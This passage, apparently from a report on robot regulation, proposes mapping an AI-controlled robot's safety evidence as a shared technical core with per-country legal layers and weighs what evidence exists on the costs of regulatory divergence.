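The usual remedy is to split each row of the mapping into a shared part and a separate part for each country. The shared part lists the technical evidence once, and each country's part gives the legal effect of that evidence there.

For the protective stop, the core would contain the clauses and edition the engineers tested against, the PL and the category, the stopping distance, the load on the arm, and the software version. It wouldn't mention any country. Each legal layer would then contain the duty, who bears it, the edition the authorities recognise, the effect of meeting it, and anything else the manufacturer or factory has to do. It would also record when somebody last checked these facts and when they are due to change. The German entry for the stop would end automatically on 20 January 2027.

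Using a core with local layers can greatly reduce the number of rows to maintain. As an invented example, suppose there are 60 pieces of evidence and seven places, and about ten pieces need special treatment in each place. Seven complete mappings would have 420 rows, while a core with seven layers would have 60 + 7 × 10 = 130. If a new version of the camera model changes six test results, the team updates six entries instead of 42. If Japan changes its notice, the team updates only the Japanese layer.

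The core works best if it meets the strictest version of each technical requirement. Recording the category alongside the PL takes almost no extra work and avoids re-examining the circuit for China. For the AI frameworks, the core should also break down the camera model's missed detections by what people wear and carry.

A manufacturer still needs legal layers even if it meets the strictest rule everywhere, because some laws depend on something other than the robot's safety. No test result can replace the Korean minister's recognition or change where the robot was made. A wheeled robot that met the strictest rule on fences also could not deliver parts across the factory.

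The weakness of layers is that somebody has to maintain them. IECEE publishes the national differences that members declare for IEC 60204-1, but takes no responsibility for their accuracy and advises readers to check with the country concerned. The entries for that standard date from 2019 to 2024. A robot manufacturer's legal layers would probably go out of date faster, because machinery law and AI law are changing. An out-of-date layer is arguably worse than none, because someone who finds a blank cell at least knows to ask a lawyer.

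### What divergence costs

The evidence that differences between countries are expensive comes mostly from organisations with an interest in reducing them. The European Commission's trade department, which negotiates mutual recognition agreements, describes the extra time and cost of testing abroad as especially burdensome for small companies (DG TRADE, *Survey on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs)*, 2023). This is plausible, because a laboratory charges roughly the same for a test whether the manufacturer sells ten robots or 10,000. SECO, which is responsible for the Swiss agreement, credits it with cutting time and cost. It reports that the agreement covers about two thirds of the trade in industrial products between Switzerland and the EU, but this figure does not measure how much money the agreement saves.

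IECEE runs the best working example of a common core with national supplements, and it has the most to gain from promoting the approach. It claims that the scheme reduces costs and gets products to market faster, and cites strong growth in the number of certificates between 1996 and 2018. Companies wouldn't keep paying for certificates they found useless, so the growth suggests that the approach works for products such as kettles and laptops. It is weaker evidence for AI-controlled robots, because their models can be updated over the network every month and countries agree less on what to test them for.

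No independent study seems to have measured how much these differences cost the manufacturer of an AI-controlled robot, or how much a layered mapping would save it. A manufacturer could make a rough estimate by separately recording the hours its team spends on repeated tests and on legal questions, because a common core mainly reduces repeated testing.

Perlo and colleagues recommend industry-led standards to provide clarity until slower legislation and international agreements arrive. For the example robot, the most useful standard might be a common test of how well it detects people, with fixed rules on lighting, clothing and posture. Every country would then have the same figure for how often the camera model misses someone, but each would still decide what to conclude from it.
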